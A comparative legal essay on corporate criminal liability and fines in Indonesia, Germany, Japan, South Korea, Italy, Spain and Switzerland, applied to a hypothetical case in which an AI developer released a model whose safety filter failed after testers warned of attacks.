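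Taniady's argument works better as an account of negligence. Taniady calls the liability vicarious but requires a causal link and sufficient fault by the people behind the system. Developers may be negligent, for example, if they ignore minimum safety standards or fail to anticipate misuse. That is liability for their own fault under Article 36, and it applies to the hospital case without new doctrine. Taniady also proposes compulsory risk assessments and a special category of liability for AI. Article 37 would require a statute of this kind if the legislature wanted strict liability for AI developers.

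### Managers and failures they do not control

The people who run a company can also be liable under the Code. As enacted in 2023, Article 49 allowed the company, its functional managers, order-givers, controllers and beneficial owners to be held liable for a corporate offence. The original elucidation to Article 48 allowed prosecutors to charge the managers alone.

In *KUHP and the limits of legal decolonization in corporate liability*, Hadylaya (2026) objects that this turns organisational failure into personal guilt, because managers carry the risk even when they do not control everything that led to the harm. Hadylaya applies legal scholar Guido Calabresi's test, which places responsibility on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. In a firm with complex supply chains and overlapping regulators, that may not be the manager whom prosecutors choose. Hadylaya also argues that the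 new procedure code adds pressure by allowing compulsory appearance and deferred prosecution.

The amended Article 49 answers part of this objection. Its first paragraph now places liability on the company, and its second allows the authorities to extend that liability to managers and the others. According to the elucidation, the purpose is to separate the criminal act from criminal liability. Putri (2026), in *Changes To Criminal Penalties For Corporations Under Law No. 1 Of 2026*, takes this to mean that the company and the people behind it remain distinct, so extending liability to individuals needs its own legal justification. The legislature also removed the passage about charging managers alone, although the Code's general elucidation still mentions that possibility.

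But the second paragraph does not expressly require any fault by the manager. Read alone, it would let a court punish a manager for the company's offence simply because of the manager's position. Article 36 is the best argument against that reading. The elucidation in Law 1/2026 on the death of a suspect also weighs against it, because it explains that one person's fault cannot pass to another. The deletion of vicarious liability from Article 37 is further evidence against that reading.

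If courts accept this, Hadylaya's objection is much weaker when applied to the release committee. The committee's members had a warning and could have delayed the launch, so they may be the people best placed to prevent the death under Calabresi's test. The objection remains serious for a manager who had a senior title but no access to the report and no say in the launch. That manager should not be liable under Article 36 unless a careful person in the same post would have asked to see the report.

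## Germany: fines on companies that cannot commit crimes

German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, but the authorities can fine it under the Act on Regulatory Offences (*Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz*, or OWiG). A regulatory offence is a breach that carries a fine but not the moral blame of a crime. Section 30 of the Act allows the authorities to fine a company for an offence by one of its managers. Section 130 makes it an offence for managers to fail to supervise their staff properly.

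### Why companies cannot commit crimes

The German Criminal Code applies only to human beings. The traditional explanation is that a company can neither act nor be guilty, since guilt means choosing to do wrong when one could have done otherwise. The point about acting is weaker, because German private law already treats directors' acts as the company's own when they sign a contract or cause damage, and criminal law could do the same. It is harder to transfer a director's guilt to the company.

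The Constitutional Court has not settled whether the legislature could create corporate crimes. In 1966, in a case about a court penalty against a book club company, it held that the guilt principle protects companies too, and that the relevant guilt is that of the people who act for the company in a responsible capacity. On that reasoning, a statute could punish a company for its managers' guilt. But in its 2015 extradition decision, the court derived the guilt principle from human dignity, which a company does not have. Opponents of corporate crime can conclude from this that a company is incapable of guilt, while supporters can argue that the principle does not protect companies and the legislature is therefore free to punish them.

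Regulatory fines avoid this argument because they do not express moral blame. They also give the authorities more freedom, because prosecutors normally have to investigate a suspected crime but can choose whether to pursue a regulatory offence.

### Section 30: an offence by a manager

A case under section 30 starts with a person who has management responsibility. SZA's *Reform of Corporate Fines* (2026), a briefing by a German law firm, gives a *de facto* managing director and an authorised signatory as examples. The section also covers board members and anyone else in a senior position who runs the business or exercises control over it. This group is wider than the French category of organs and representatives, because someone with powers of control can qualify without power to represent the company.

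The manager must have committed a crime or a regulatory offence, with whatever intent or negligence that offence requires. The offence must also have breached one of the company's own duties, such as a duty to keep its products safe, or have enriched the company or been meant to. Paying a bribe to win the company a contract meets this second requirement, but knocking down a cyclist on the way to work does not. If both requirements are met, the authorities may fine the company, whether or not they also punish the manager.

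### Section 130: a failure to supervise

Many offences in a large company are the work of employees who manage nothing, and section 30 does not cover them. Section 130 deals with the people who should have supervised them. It places a duty of supervision on the owner of a business. Where the owner is a company, another provision of the Act extends the duty to its directors and to managers who run part of the business for them. They commit a regulatory offence if:

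- they intentionally or negligently fail to take the supervisory measures needed to prevent breaches of the owner's duties;
- someone in the business commits such a breach, and the law punishes it with a criminal penalty or a fine; and
- proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much harder.

The manager need only have been at fault in supervising. A director who never checks anything cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody could have predicted the particular offence that followed.

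The Act does not define the necessary measures, except to mention the careful selection and monitoring of supervisors. Oppenhoff's *Federal Council Suggests Clarifying Section 130 of the Administrative Offenses Act* explains that courts and companies have developed the standards in practice. A company therefore cannot be sure that a court will find its compliance programme adequate.

The two sections work together because section 30 requires an offence by a manager, and a manager's failure to supervise is itself an offence. Suppose that a technician at a chemical plant illegally dumps waste in a river. The technician is not a manager, so section 30 does not apply directly. But if the plant's director never checked how staff disposed of waste, the director has breached section 130, and the authorities can fine the company for that breach. A French court could convict the company only if it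 found that an organ or representative of the company had committed the pollution offence itself.

### Fines without an identified manager

The authorities can fine a company even if they never opened proceedings against the manager or later dropped them. They cannot do so if the law bars prosecution of the offence, for example because a time limit has expired. German courts also accept that the manager need not be identified, as long as the court is satisfied that someone with management responsibility committed the offence with the required fault. If only board members could have authorised a secret account for bribes, for example, the court need not establish which of them did.

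This resembles the reasoning that the French Cour de cassation adopted in 2006 and moved away from in 2011, and it carries the same risk of presuming a manager's fault after every accident. Section 130 reduces that risk because supervision is management's job, so the complete absence of a necessary control suggests a breach by management. The inference is much weaker when a control existed but failed, since everyone responsible for it may have taken reasonable care.

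### Punishment and the removal of profit

A German corporate fine can have two parts. The punitive part is capped at €10 million if the manager's crime was intentional and €5 million if it was negligent. The other part removes the economic benefit the company gained, and it has no fixed maximum because the Act allows the authorities to exceed the cap where necessary to take away the whole benefit.

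In the diesel emissions cases, most of each fine removed the company's economic benefit, and only a small part was punitive. In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion for failures of supervision in its engine development department. These failures had contributed to the sale of 10.7 million vehicles with illegal emissions software between 2007 and 2015. The punitive part was €5 million, the maximum for negligence, and the other €995 million removed Volkswagen's benefit. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, received a fine of €800 million that October, of which €5 million was punitive. Porsche received a fine of €535 million in May 2019, of which €4 million was punitive. The punitive parts made up about 0.6% of the three fines combined.

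When the authorities calculate the benefit, they deduct costs but can include money that the company saved by breaking the rules. Volkswagen had sold millions of cars at a profit, but a frontier developer may earn large revenue from a model and still lose money on it. The authorities might then have little to remove except what the developer saved by skipping safety work, and the cap on the punitive part of the fine would matter much more.

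The maximum fine for a failure to supervise depends on what the employee did. If the employee's breach was a crime, the manager faces a fine of up to €1 million, or half that for negligence, and the Act multiplies these amounts by ten for the company. If the breach was only a regulatory offence, the maximum for that offence applies, which is usually much lower. Baker McKenzie's *Germany Tightens Sanctions Enforcement* gives the example of reckless breaches of certain EU sanctions on goods with both civilian and military uses. The maximum corporate fine rose from €500,000 to €10 million when the legislature made those breaches crimes.

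### The failed Corporate Sanctions Act and the 2026 bill

In 2020 the federal government proposed to replace this system with a Corporate Sanctions Act (*Verbandssanktionengesetz*). For companies with an average annual turnover above €100 million, the bill capped fines at 10% of turnover for intentional crimes and 5% for negligent ones. It would also have required prosecutors to investigate companies. A company would have been liable for an ordinary employee's crime if suitable precautions by its managers would have prevented it or made it much harder. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that any manager was personally at fault. The governing parties could not agree on the bill, and it lapsed in 2021.

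In 2026 the government of Chancellor Friedrich Merz chose a narrower reform. An EU directive on environmental crime required stronger sanctions against companies, and the government used the bill implementing it to propose higher maximum fines under section 30 for all crimes, including causing death by negligence. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026) would raise the maximum punitive fine to €40 million for intentional crimes and €20 million for negligent ones.

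The reform would change less for companies whose managers only failed to supervise properly. The bill as introduced raises the maximum fine for crimes by managers, but not for failure to supervise, which is a regulatory offence. Under the bill, the punitive part of Volkswagen's fine would still have been €5 million.

| What the manager did | Maximum punitive fine on the company before the reform | Maximum under the bill as introduced |
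|---|---|---|
| Committed an intentional crime | €10 million | €40 million |
| Committed a negligent crime | €5 million | €20 million |
| Intentionally failed to supervise, and an employee committed a crime | €10 million | €10 million |
| Negligently failed to supervise, and an employee committed a crime | €5 million | €5 million |

The bill also contains Germany's first general statutory criteria for setting corporate fines. Until now, prosecutors' discretion and case law have governed the amount, according to Mondaq's *Germany Raises Corporate Fine Caps And Formalises Corporate Assessment Criteria*. Under the bill, the authorities would start from the gravity of the offence, the company's own blame and its financial position. They would then weigh the circumstances for and against the company, such as:

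- the extent and duration of the offence and the harm it caused;
- the offender's motives;
- earlier offences for which the company was responsible;
- the company's efforts to uncover the offence and repair the damage;
- precautions against offences that the company took before or after the event; and
- the consequences that the company has already suffered.

A compliance programme would therefore count in the company's favour but would not guarantee a lower fine. SZA reports that the government's explanatory memorandum rules out credit for "paper compliance". A programme that serves to conceal violations could increase the fine. Gleiss Lutz's *Compliance & Investigations* notes that many authorities and courts already apply these criteria.

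The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, first debated the bill on 11 June 2026, and its legal affairs committee heard experts on 6 July. The bill had not become law by 31 August, and the existing caps apply until a new act takes effect.

Several critics objected that the bill went further than EU law required. Rettenmaier (2026), an expert at the July hearing, made this point about the higher caps and also opposed a planned change to the time limit for prosecuting failures to supervise. DIHK, the national association of chambers of commerce, noted that the justice ministry had acknowledged, when explaining an earlier draft, that the negligence cap went beyond EU requirements. The federal bar, BRAK (2026), questioned the evidence for tougher law, particularly the claim that environmental crime had risen significantly. That is a reasonable objection to new environmental offences, but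 it has little bearing on whether €10 million is enough to punish a large company for bribery or a death.

The Green party's motion, *Entschließung* (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2026), called for tougher fines based on a percentage of turnover. EU law lets member states choose between such fines and fixed amounts, and the percentage in the EU sanctions directive is 5%. At that rate, the maximum exceeds €40 million once a company's turnover passes €800 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, it would be €5 billion. In *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht*, Petzsche and Bohn (2026) welcomed the bill overall but counted its choice of upper limit among its missed opportunities.

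The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, criticised the bill for exceeding EU requirements in several places, in an opinion that the Bundesregierung (2026) forwarded to the Bundestag. It also wanted companies to know what the law expected of them, so it proposed adding five elements of a compliance programme to section 130, listed by Oppenhoff as careful selection and supervision of staff, regular risk assessment, internal rules with training, a confidential channel for reports, and the investigation and punishment of misconduct. The Bundesrat also proposed that appropriate precautions should always reduce the fine. The government rejected both proposals on 24 June. Its version would leave the courts to decide what the supervisory duty requires, and whoever sets the fine to decide how much weight to give a compliance programme.

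### Attribution in the hospital case

The members of the release committee probably have management responsibility, because they decide whether a model goes on sale. If one of them negligently caused the patient's death by approving the launch, that crime would also breach the developer's duty to protect the public from a dangerous product. The authorities could then fine the developer under section 30 alone. They would not need to establish which member was negligent if they were certain that at least one was.

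Section 130 matters if the committee voted with reasonable care but nobody checked the work it relied on. Suppose the committee approved the launch on condition that the filter blocked the attacks in the testers' report, but the engineers never tried those attacks and the director in charge of engineering had no procedure for checking whether they had. The testers' written warning makes it hard to argue that such a check was unnecessary, and the check would very probably have exposed the omission before the launch. The director's failure to supervise would then be the manager's offence that section 30 requires, and the punitive part of the fine could reach €5 million if the director was negligent.

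But the prosecution would still have to prove a punishable breach by the engineers. The user's attack does not count as one, because the user does not work in the developer's business. If the engineers are charged with causing death by negligence, the prosecution has to show that their carelessness led to the death. The test for supervision is easier to meet, but it applies only to the director. If the engineers did competent work and the filter failed anyway, there is no breach that better supervision should have prevented, and the developer would avoid a fine under section 130 even if its management was chaotic.

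Specific safety rules for AI developers would make the section easier to use. If a statute imposed a fine for releasing a model without testing its filter, the failure to test would itself be the breach, and the prosecution would not have to link it to the patient's death. The maximum fine would then depend on the amount set by that statute.

The German subsidiary has a better defence than the US developer. Its managers did not vote on the launch and had no authority over the engineers, so they did not breach a duty to supervise them. They would be responsible for supervising their own staff, which would matter if, for example, those staff had received warnings from German hospitals and failed to pass them on.

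## Japan and South Korea: companies punished only under particular statutes

Prosecutors in Japan and South Korea can charge a company only if the statute that was broken contains a dual liability clause, whereas French and Indonesian prosecutors can charge a company with almost any offence in the criminal code. Neither the Japanese nor the South Korean criminal code has such a clause, so a Japanese court could not convict the developer in the hospital case of causing death by negligence, however careless its release committee had been.

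### How a dual liability clause works

As a rule, only human beings can commit crimes in Japan. Article 8 of the Penal Code (Japanese Law Translation, *Penal Code*, 1907) applies the Code's general rules to offences in all other statutes unless those statutes provide otherwise. A dual liability clause does so, and Chambers' *White-Collar Crime 2025* (2025), a guide by the Tokyo law firm Iwata Godo, cites Article 8 as the basis for punishing companies.

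Article 32 of the Waste Disposal Act is a typical clause, which Nishimoto (2022) reproduces in the conference talk *企業の刑事責任とCorporate Moral Agency*. When a company's representative, agent or employee breaks one of the listed provisions "in connection with the business" of the company, the court fines the company "in addition to punishing the offender".

In the earlier example, a technician at a chemical plant illegally dumps waste in a river. In Japan, the prosecution must prove that the technician worked for the company, committed the offence and did so in connection with the company's business. It need not prove that any manager knew of the dumping or failed to check for it. The court presumes that the company was negligent in choosing or supervising the technician, and convicts unless the company proves that it took due care. In Germany, the authorities would have to prove the failure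 of supervision. A Japanese court can also convict the company without convicting the technician, as long as the prosecution proves the technician's offence.

The presumption comes from a November 1957 judgment of the Supreme Court of Japan, not from the text of the Waste Disposal Act. The case concerned a business owner whose staff had evaded a tax on admission tickets. The owner argued that the clause in the tax statute unconstitutionally punished people who had done nothing wrong. The court replied that the clause presumed negligence by the owner, so it did not punish the innocent. The defence also argued that the staff had evaded the tax to pocket the money, but the court considered this irrelevant because they had still acted in connection with the business. This test looks wider than the French one, which excludes acts done exclusively for personal ends.

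Three of the judges agreed with the result but thought that the majority had misread the statute. Justice Shimoiizaka pointed out that some clauses, such as the one in the Fire Service Act, expressly excuse an owner who proves due care. Others require the owner to have neglected supervision or taken some part in the offence. Many more, in statutes on subjects from food hygiene to broadcasting, punish the owner as well as the employee without setting any conditions, and the tax clause was one of these. Shimoiizaka would have enforced it as written. He reasoned that a business takes the profits and losses of everything its employees do for it, so it should answer for their offences too, at least where the penalty is a fine for breaking regulations. His reading of the text is hard to fault. The majority kept a link to personal guilt by adding a defence that the legislature had put into some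 clauses and left out of others.

In March 1965 the Supreme Court of Japan extended the presumption of fault to companies whose ordinary employees had committed offences. Several companies had broken foreign exchange controls, and one argued that the presumption amounted to liability without fault because no employer could prove due care in practice. The court relied on its earlier rulings and did not discuss whether employers could prove it. If the offender is the company's representative, supervision is not at issue, because Japanese lawyers treat the representative's offence as the company's.

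Chambers also notes that a parent company is not criminally liable for its subsidiary's offence merely because the two belong to the same group, and that an offending company's criminal liability ends if it merges into another company. In France, that liability can pass to the absorbing company.

### Statutes that matter to AI developers

Under Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code, a person who causes death through negligence in the course of their work faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million. In the hospital case, prosecutors could charge members of the release committee or the engineers who built the filter, but not the developer itself.

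They already proceed this way after ordinary accidents. In September 2026 two men went on trial in Hakodate over a go-kart event at which a kart left the course and killed a two-year-old boy. One was in charge of the event and the other had designed and run the course. Both deny negligence, and the first man's lawyers say he was in no position to take safety measures. The car dealer that organised the event is not a defendant in the criminal trial, but the boy's parents are suing it and others for ¥130 million, according to STV's *イベント責任者の男ら２人“無罪”主張*.

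The outcome of prosecuting executives varies with the size of the firm. After a ski-tour bus crash killed 15 people near Karuizawa in 2016, a court convicted the bus company's president and its operations manager in June 2023, as Funayama reports in *輸送安全を担う企業トップの過失犯*; both appealed. Courts acquitted all four former presidents of JR West, a much larger company, over the 2005 Fukuchiyama line derailment. Hiroshi Yasuhara, a retired judge quoted in Japan Today's *The latest court decision showed the reality*, concluded that the more senior an official is, the harder conviction becomes. The lack of corporate liability therefore matters most in large organisations, where the people who set policy are furthest from the accident.

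Prosecutors can use such clauses against companies for some other offences that an AI developer's staff might commit. The maximum fine for companies varies greatly between clauses, but Iwao found that in more than 90% of provisions it is still the same as for an individual.

| Statute | Relevant offence | Dual liability clause | Maximum fine for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the Protection of Personal Information | Supplying or misusing a personal database for wrongful gain | Yes (Article 184) | ¥100 million |
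| Act on child prostitution and child pornography | Distributing sexual abuse images of children | Yes (Article 11) | ¥5 million |
| Unfair Competition Prevention Act | Stealing or misusing trade secrets | Yes (Article 22) | ¥1 billion in the most serious cases |
| Act on unauthorised computer access | Logging in with another person's credentials | No | None |
| Penal Code | Causing death by negligence; creating malicious software | No | None |

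The offences in the first three rows require intent. A court can therefore fine the developer if an engineer steals a rival's training data to improve its model, but it cannot use these statutes if a committee carelessly releases a dangerous model. The statutes also require that someone who works for the company commit an offence. If a user generates illegal images, prosecutors would have to show that an employee was complicit, which was the central difficulty in the Winny file-sharing case.

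Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 carries no penalties, so it does not fill the gap. It calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy, and it lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance and advice. A developer that ignores the advice commits no offence, so a dual liability clause would have nothing to apply to. The legislature could change this without amending the Penal Code, for example by making it an offence to release a model without testing its filters and adding a dual liability clause.

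### The campaign for an organisational penalty

Families who lost relatives in the Fukuchiyama line derailment have joined with lawyers and others to campaign for an "organisational penalty" (*soshikibatsu*). Kyodo News (2024) reported that they were still calling for legislation at the nineteenth anniversary. Their draft, which Nishimoto reproduces, is in effect a dual liability clause for Article 211. If a representative, agent or employee commits that offence in the company's business and someone dies, the court could fine the company up to ¥5 million. Private companies could face a higher fine, up to the value of their net assets in the previous financial year.

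In the railway case, the prosecution would first have had to prove that the driver was negligent in taking a curve at 116 km/h when the limit was 70. If it succeeded, JR West would have had to prove that its own precautions were adequate. The campaigners hope that this burden would make companies explain in court what went wrong.

Several Japanese criminal lawyers doubt that JR West would have been guilty even under such a law, given that the courts found no negligence by its former presidents. That finding would not necessarily clear the company, which would have to prove that it was careful. Prosecutors' failure to prove that a president was negligent does not prove that. But if a court were satisfied that nobody in management could have foreseen the accident, the company would probably have proved its defence.

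The larger problem for AI is that the draft still requires one guilty individual. The train driver was plainly going too fast, but a model's release may involve a tester, an engineer and a committee member who each made a small mistake or none at all.

Some scholars would hold a company liable even if no single person committed the offence. Tomomi Kawasaki argues that a company has a duty, separate from those of its managers, to run a sound compliance programme, and is negligent if it does not. Ryosuke Higuchi thinks this approach could punish companies too lightly and would instead add together the minor contributions of several people. Critics reply that adding up individuals' acts leads back to the old method of identifying the company with its staff. Takahashi, in a recent survey of the debate, favours a theory that combines the two approaches.

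Nishimoto uses the JR West derailment to argue for looking at the organisation as a whole. The families and the company reviewed the derailment together and found that JR West had raised speeds, introduced new trains and tightened its timetable without coordinating these changes with its plan for automatic braking equipment. Engineers and executives had worked separately, and nobody had noticed the danger. The hospital case would be similar if the testers' report had never reached the release committee. Nishimoto would call that a breach by the company itself, though a court would still need a standard for how well a company must coordinate its departments.

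### The economy ministry's proposal

Japan's economy ministry (METI) has been more concerned with getting evidence from companies. METI (2020) proposed combining strict liability with deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors suspend the case against a company that cooperates. According to Iwao, a company that refused would face heavy fines and could lose the certification for its service. The authorities would no longer try to blame an accident on particular individuals.

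Slides published by Japan's Digital Agency (2024) for a working group on self-driving cars explain the reasoning. The manufacturer holds nearly all the information about how its cars perform, and prosecutors cannot prove negligence without it. Heavier penalties make this worse, because they give the manufacturer more reason to hide or destroy evidence. The slides call this the "perverse effect", a term from Arlen's 1994 work. They also argue that severe corporate penalties in the United States achieved little until prosecutors adopted deferred prosecution on a large scale around 2003. In *意見書*, an opinion for the same working group, Inatani (2024) proposes also using manufacturers' information to keep safety standards up to date.

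A developer that expects severe punishment for a known danger may prefer not to commission a report like the testers' report in the hospital case, or to have its staff give their warnings orally. Deferred prosecution would reward a developer for handing such a report over. It is less clear that the developer in the hospital case deserves this reward, because the ministry designed the scheme for accidents that nobody could foresee, and the developer's own testers had foreseen the attack.

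Iwao objects that the opacity of AI does not excuse the people who make business decisions around it. A limited number of departments and executives decide a company's strategy, and investigators can find them. This applies especially to the release committee, since it was asked whether to launch the model, not how the model worked. Companies may also exploit a system that depends on their cooperation. Inatani's *共同規制枠組の実効化に向けた法的責任制度のリ・デザイン* (2020) lists moral hazard and regulatory capture among the problems of sharing regulation with industry.

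Strict liability would also abandon the defence of due care that the Supreme Court read into the clauses in 1957. Shimoiizaka saw no constitutional bar to punishment without fault, but the majority's reading suggests that it saw one. Deferred prosecution would need new legislation too, because Japan's existing plea bargaining system, which dates from 2016, lets suspects benefit only by helping with cases against other people. The ministry's governance group returned to the subject in a later report (METI, 2025). A separate study group, which began meeting in August 2025, is examining civil liability for AI (EU-Japan Centre, 2025).

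### South Korea after the Constitutional Court's rulings

South Korean judges have treated dual liability clauses differently from Japanese judges. In the 2007 case on unlicensed medical practice, only the dissenting judge wanted to uphold the clause in the way the Japanese court had fifty years earlier. The Constitutional Court extended its requirement of fault to companies in 2009, and the legislature has since rewritten clauses to excuse a company that was not negligent in supervising its staff. In 2010, however, the court accepted that a company is directly responsible for an offence by its representative, even without a separate failure of supervision.

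South Korea has also gone further than Japan on fatal accidents. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, covers deaths at work and "serious civic accidents", which include deaths caused by a defect in the design, manufacture or management of a product. The Act requires the chief executive, or whoever holds equivalent responsibility, to provide the staff, budget and inspections needed for safety. A chief executive whose breach of this duty causes a death faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won unless it took due care. Prosecutors therefore have to show that the chief executive neglected the safety system and that the neglect led to the death, without having to trace the defect to an order from the top.

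Before the law passed, the Korea Employers Federation and 30 other business organisations opposed it, considering its penalties unprecedented worldwide and too focused on punishment after the event (Sung, *30 Economic Organizations Including KEC "Serious Accident Punishment Act, Excessive Regulation Unprecedented*, November 2020). Jeong (2026), a lawyer, counts 623 deaths from employers' safety violations in 2022, 597 in 2023 and 589 in 2024, and calls the improvement minimal. These figures do not show whether the Act reduced deaths, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it, and they cover workplaces rather than products. The Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission is now preparing guidelines for the offence, which may make sentences more predictable.

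Whether the Act could apply to an AI developer depends largely on whether a model is a "product". Article 2 defines a product as a manufactured or processed movable, including one that forms part of another movable or of a building. Under the Korean Civil Act, a movable must be a physical object, electricity or another natural force that people can control. A model that customers use over the internet does not fit easily into any of these categories. A prosecutor might compare it to electricity, which is also intangible and reaches customers through a network, but software is not a natural force, and courts are not allowed to extend a criminal statute by analogy. The European Union's 2024 directive on civil liability for defective products avoids this difficulty by expressly including software.

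The Act more easily covers a model built into a surgical robot or a car, because the machine is a movable and the software is part of how it works. The manufacturer's chief executive would be the more obvious defendant. Prosecutors could pursue the head of the model's developer only if they showed that the developer controlled the production or supply of the machine, or that the model counted as a product in its own right.

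In the hospital case the user reached the model online, so the Act probably does not apply to the developer. It might apply to the hospital, because the Act covers large hospitals as public facilities, and a death caused by a defect in the management of such a facility is also a serious civic accident. If the hospital had neglected the security of its systems, its head could be charged under the Act.

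## Italy, Spain and Switzerland: liability for a badly organised company

Kawasaki's proposal for Japan would treat a company as negligent if it did not run a sound compliance programme. Similar laws are already in force in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Under these laws, somebody inside the company must normally still have committed an offence, but the case against the company also depends on whether it was organised to prevent the offence or, in Switzerland, to identify the offender. A good compliance programme can lower a company's fine in Germany, but in Italy and Spain it can lead to an acquittal.

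### Italy's closed list of offences

Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 labels corporate liability administrative. This helped to avoid a conflict with Article 27 of the Italian constitution, under which criminal responsibility is personal. In 2014 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, ruled on a fire that had killed seven workers at ThyssenKrupp's steelworks in Turin. The court described liability under the decree as a third kind, with features of both criminal and administrative law. It found this liability compatible with the guilt principle because the company answers for its own defective organisation.

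The decree applies only to offences on a closed list. The original list mainly covered bribery and fraud against public bodies, and the legislature has since added many other offences, including computer crime, money laundering and pollution. In 2007 it added causing death by negligence, but only where the offender broke workplace health and safety rules.

That restriction helped the companies charged over the Viareggio rail disaster of 2009. A train carrying liquefied gas derailed, and the resulting fire killed more than thirty people, many of them in nearby homes. In 2021 the Court of Cassation held that these deaths did not fall under the workplace safety rules, so the companies were not liable under the decree.

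Article 5 also requires that the offence be committed in the company's interest or to its advantage. Interest refers to what the offender was trying to achieve, and advantage to what the company gained. Either is enough, but the company is not liable if the offender acted only in their own interest or that of third parties.

No company gains from a fatal accident, so in the ThyssenKrupp case the court applied the test to the careless conduct rather than to the deaths, and counted the money saved on fire protection as an advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* applies the same reasoning to AI. A company that omits safety measures may save on checks and staff, or get its system to market sooner.

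### Senior managers, subordinates and the compliance defence

The decree has different rules for offences by senior managers and by their subordinates. Its text is annexed to Kenvue's *Modello di organizzazione, gestione e controllo testo del decreto legislativo n. 231/2001*, part of a consumer-health company's own compliance programme. Senior managers are those who represent or run the company, or a unit of it with financial and functional autonomy, as well as anyone who manages and controls it in practice. If one of them commits a listed offence, the company is liable unless it proves all of the following under Article 6:

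- before the offence, its management had adopted and effectively implemented a compliance programme suited to preventing offences of that kind;
- a supervisory body with independent powers was monitoring the programme and keeping it up to date;
- the offender got round the programme by fraud; and
- the supervisory body did not neglect its work.

Article 7 makes the company liable for a subordinate's offence if a failure of direction or supervision made the offence possible. The prosecution must prove that failure, and there is no such failure in law if the company had adopted an effective programme before the offence. The rule resembles section 130 of the German Act, but under Article 7 the prosecution does not have to show that a particular manager was personally at fault.

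The requirement of fraud fits bribery better than accidents, because a manager who carelessly approves a dangerous machine is not deceiving anyone. For negligent offences, the test in Italian practice therefore tends to be whether the manager knowingly broke the programme's rules even though the supervisory body was doing its job.

Under Article 8, the company can be liable even if nobody has identified the offender. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, expects this to matter for AI because so many people inside and outside a company develop, configure and supervise a system. A court must still find that someone connected with the company committed the offence and decide whether that person was senior, since this determines which rule applies.

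### Working programmes and paper programmes

The ThyssenKrupp case shows how a programme can fail because its supervisors are not independent. One member of the company's supervisory body was the manager in charge of safety, so he was in effect checking his own department. The courts rejected the defence and fined the company €1 million.

The construction company Impregilo did better, but only after years of litigation. Staff had followed the programme's procedure for preparing press releases, but the chairman and chief executive then altered the figures, giving the market false information about the group's finances. A Milan judge acquitted the company in 2009. The Court of Cassation set the acquittal aside in 2013, partly because it doubted that the supervisory body had enough power over what the executives published. The same court finally cleared the company in a judgment published in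 2022.

The 2022 judgment makes the defence more realistic. The judges held that an offence does not in itself prove that the programme was inadequate, because otherwise no company could ever use the defence. A court must work out what a suitable programme would have required and whether it would have prevented the offence or made it less likely. If the company followed recognised guidelines, a judge who finds its programme inadequate must explain why.

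Confindustria, Italy's main employers' federation, publishes some of those guidelines. Its *Linee Guida* summarises the test as whether the company had adopted and effectively implemented a suitable programme before the offence. But the guidelines cannot show that a particular company's staff follow its rules, and a programme copied from the guidelines may be useless for a business with unusual risks.

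Reported acquittals based on a compliance programme are rare, which suggests that Italian judges do not easily accept programmes that exist only on paper. The number of acquittals does not show how often the defence would succeed, however, because courts never fully test many programmes. Prosecutors may decide not to charge well-organised companies, and many other companies agree a penalty instead of going to trial. The decree also encourages companies to improve after an offence, since a company that compensates the victims, gives up its profit and corrects its organisation before trial can avoid bans on its activities and receive a lower fine.

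The rules may soon change. On 4 August 2026 the government approved a bill to revise the decree, as NT+ Diritto's *Riforma 231, AI Act e riordino Corte conti* (2026) reported.

### Spain: who must prove the defect

Article 31 bis of the Spanish criminal code, introduced in 2010 and revised in 2015, follows the Italian model closely but makes the liability explicitly criminal. It covers offences by representatives, decision-makers and people with powers of organisation and control, if they act on the company's behalf and for its direct or indirect benefit. It also covers offences by subordinates, if those in charge seriously neglected their duty to supervise them. Since 2015, a compliance programme has exempted the company from liability on conditions almost identical to Italy's. Spain also limits corporate liability to a closed list of offences, those for which the code expressly provides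 it.

The wording of the exemption suggests that the company must prove it qualifies. Spain's public prosecutor's office took that view in a circular of January 2016. A month later, the Supreme Court disagreed in ruling 154/2016, which concerned companies that traffickers had used to move cocaine hidden in machinery between Venezuela and Spain. The majority held that the absence of effective controls is the core of the company's own offence, so the prosecution must prove that absence, just as it must prove the elements of an offence by a human defendant.

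The court split eight to seven on this point. The minority agreed that the companies were guilty but thought the prosecution needed to prove only the individual's offence and its link to the company. In their view, a company that wants an exemption should produce the evidence for it, as a person who pleads self-defence must.

The minority's reading is closer to the text, since the article lists the conditions under which a company "shall be exempt". The majority's reading is easier to reconcile with the guilt principle, since it does not let a court convict a company merely because its programme might have been defective. The difference matters most when nobody can establish whether a control worked, because the company then wins under the majority's rule and loses under the minority's.

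That could easily happen with an AI developer, which holds most of the evidence, as the carmakers do in the Japanese debate. A prosecutor would need to seize the records of the developer's filter tests and have experts explain them before arguing that the testing procedure was defective.

### Switzerland: when nobody can find the offender

In Switzerland, a company is liable if someone commits a crime in the course of its business and the crime cannot be attributed to a particular person because the company is poorly organised. This rule, in the first paragraph of Article 102 of the criminal code, has been in force since October 2003. It is not limited to listed offences, so it covers causing death by negligence. The maximum fine is 5 million Swiss francs.

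This paragraph applies when a company's poor organisation prevents prosecutors from identifying the offender. Poor organisation that only allowed the crime to happen is not enough. Suppose a factory has excellent safety equipment but no record of who was on duty. If a worker negligently kills a visitor and nobody can establish which worker it was, the company may be liable. If the factory instead has terrible equipment but a perfect duty roster that lets prosecutors identify the worker, the company is not liable under this paragraph.

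The second paragraph is closer to Italian law. For a short list of offences, including bribery, money laundering and the financing of terrorism, the company is liable if it failed to take all reasonable organisational measures to prevent the offence. This applies whether or not prosecutors can also identify and punish an individual.

Even then, bad organisation is not a crime on its own. In 2005 a post office in Solothurn paid out 4.6 million francs in cash that came from fraud, and prosecutors charged Swiss Post with failing to prevent money laundering. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the company's acquittal in 2016 because the prosecution had not proved that any employee had committed money laundering with the necessary intent.

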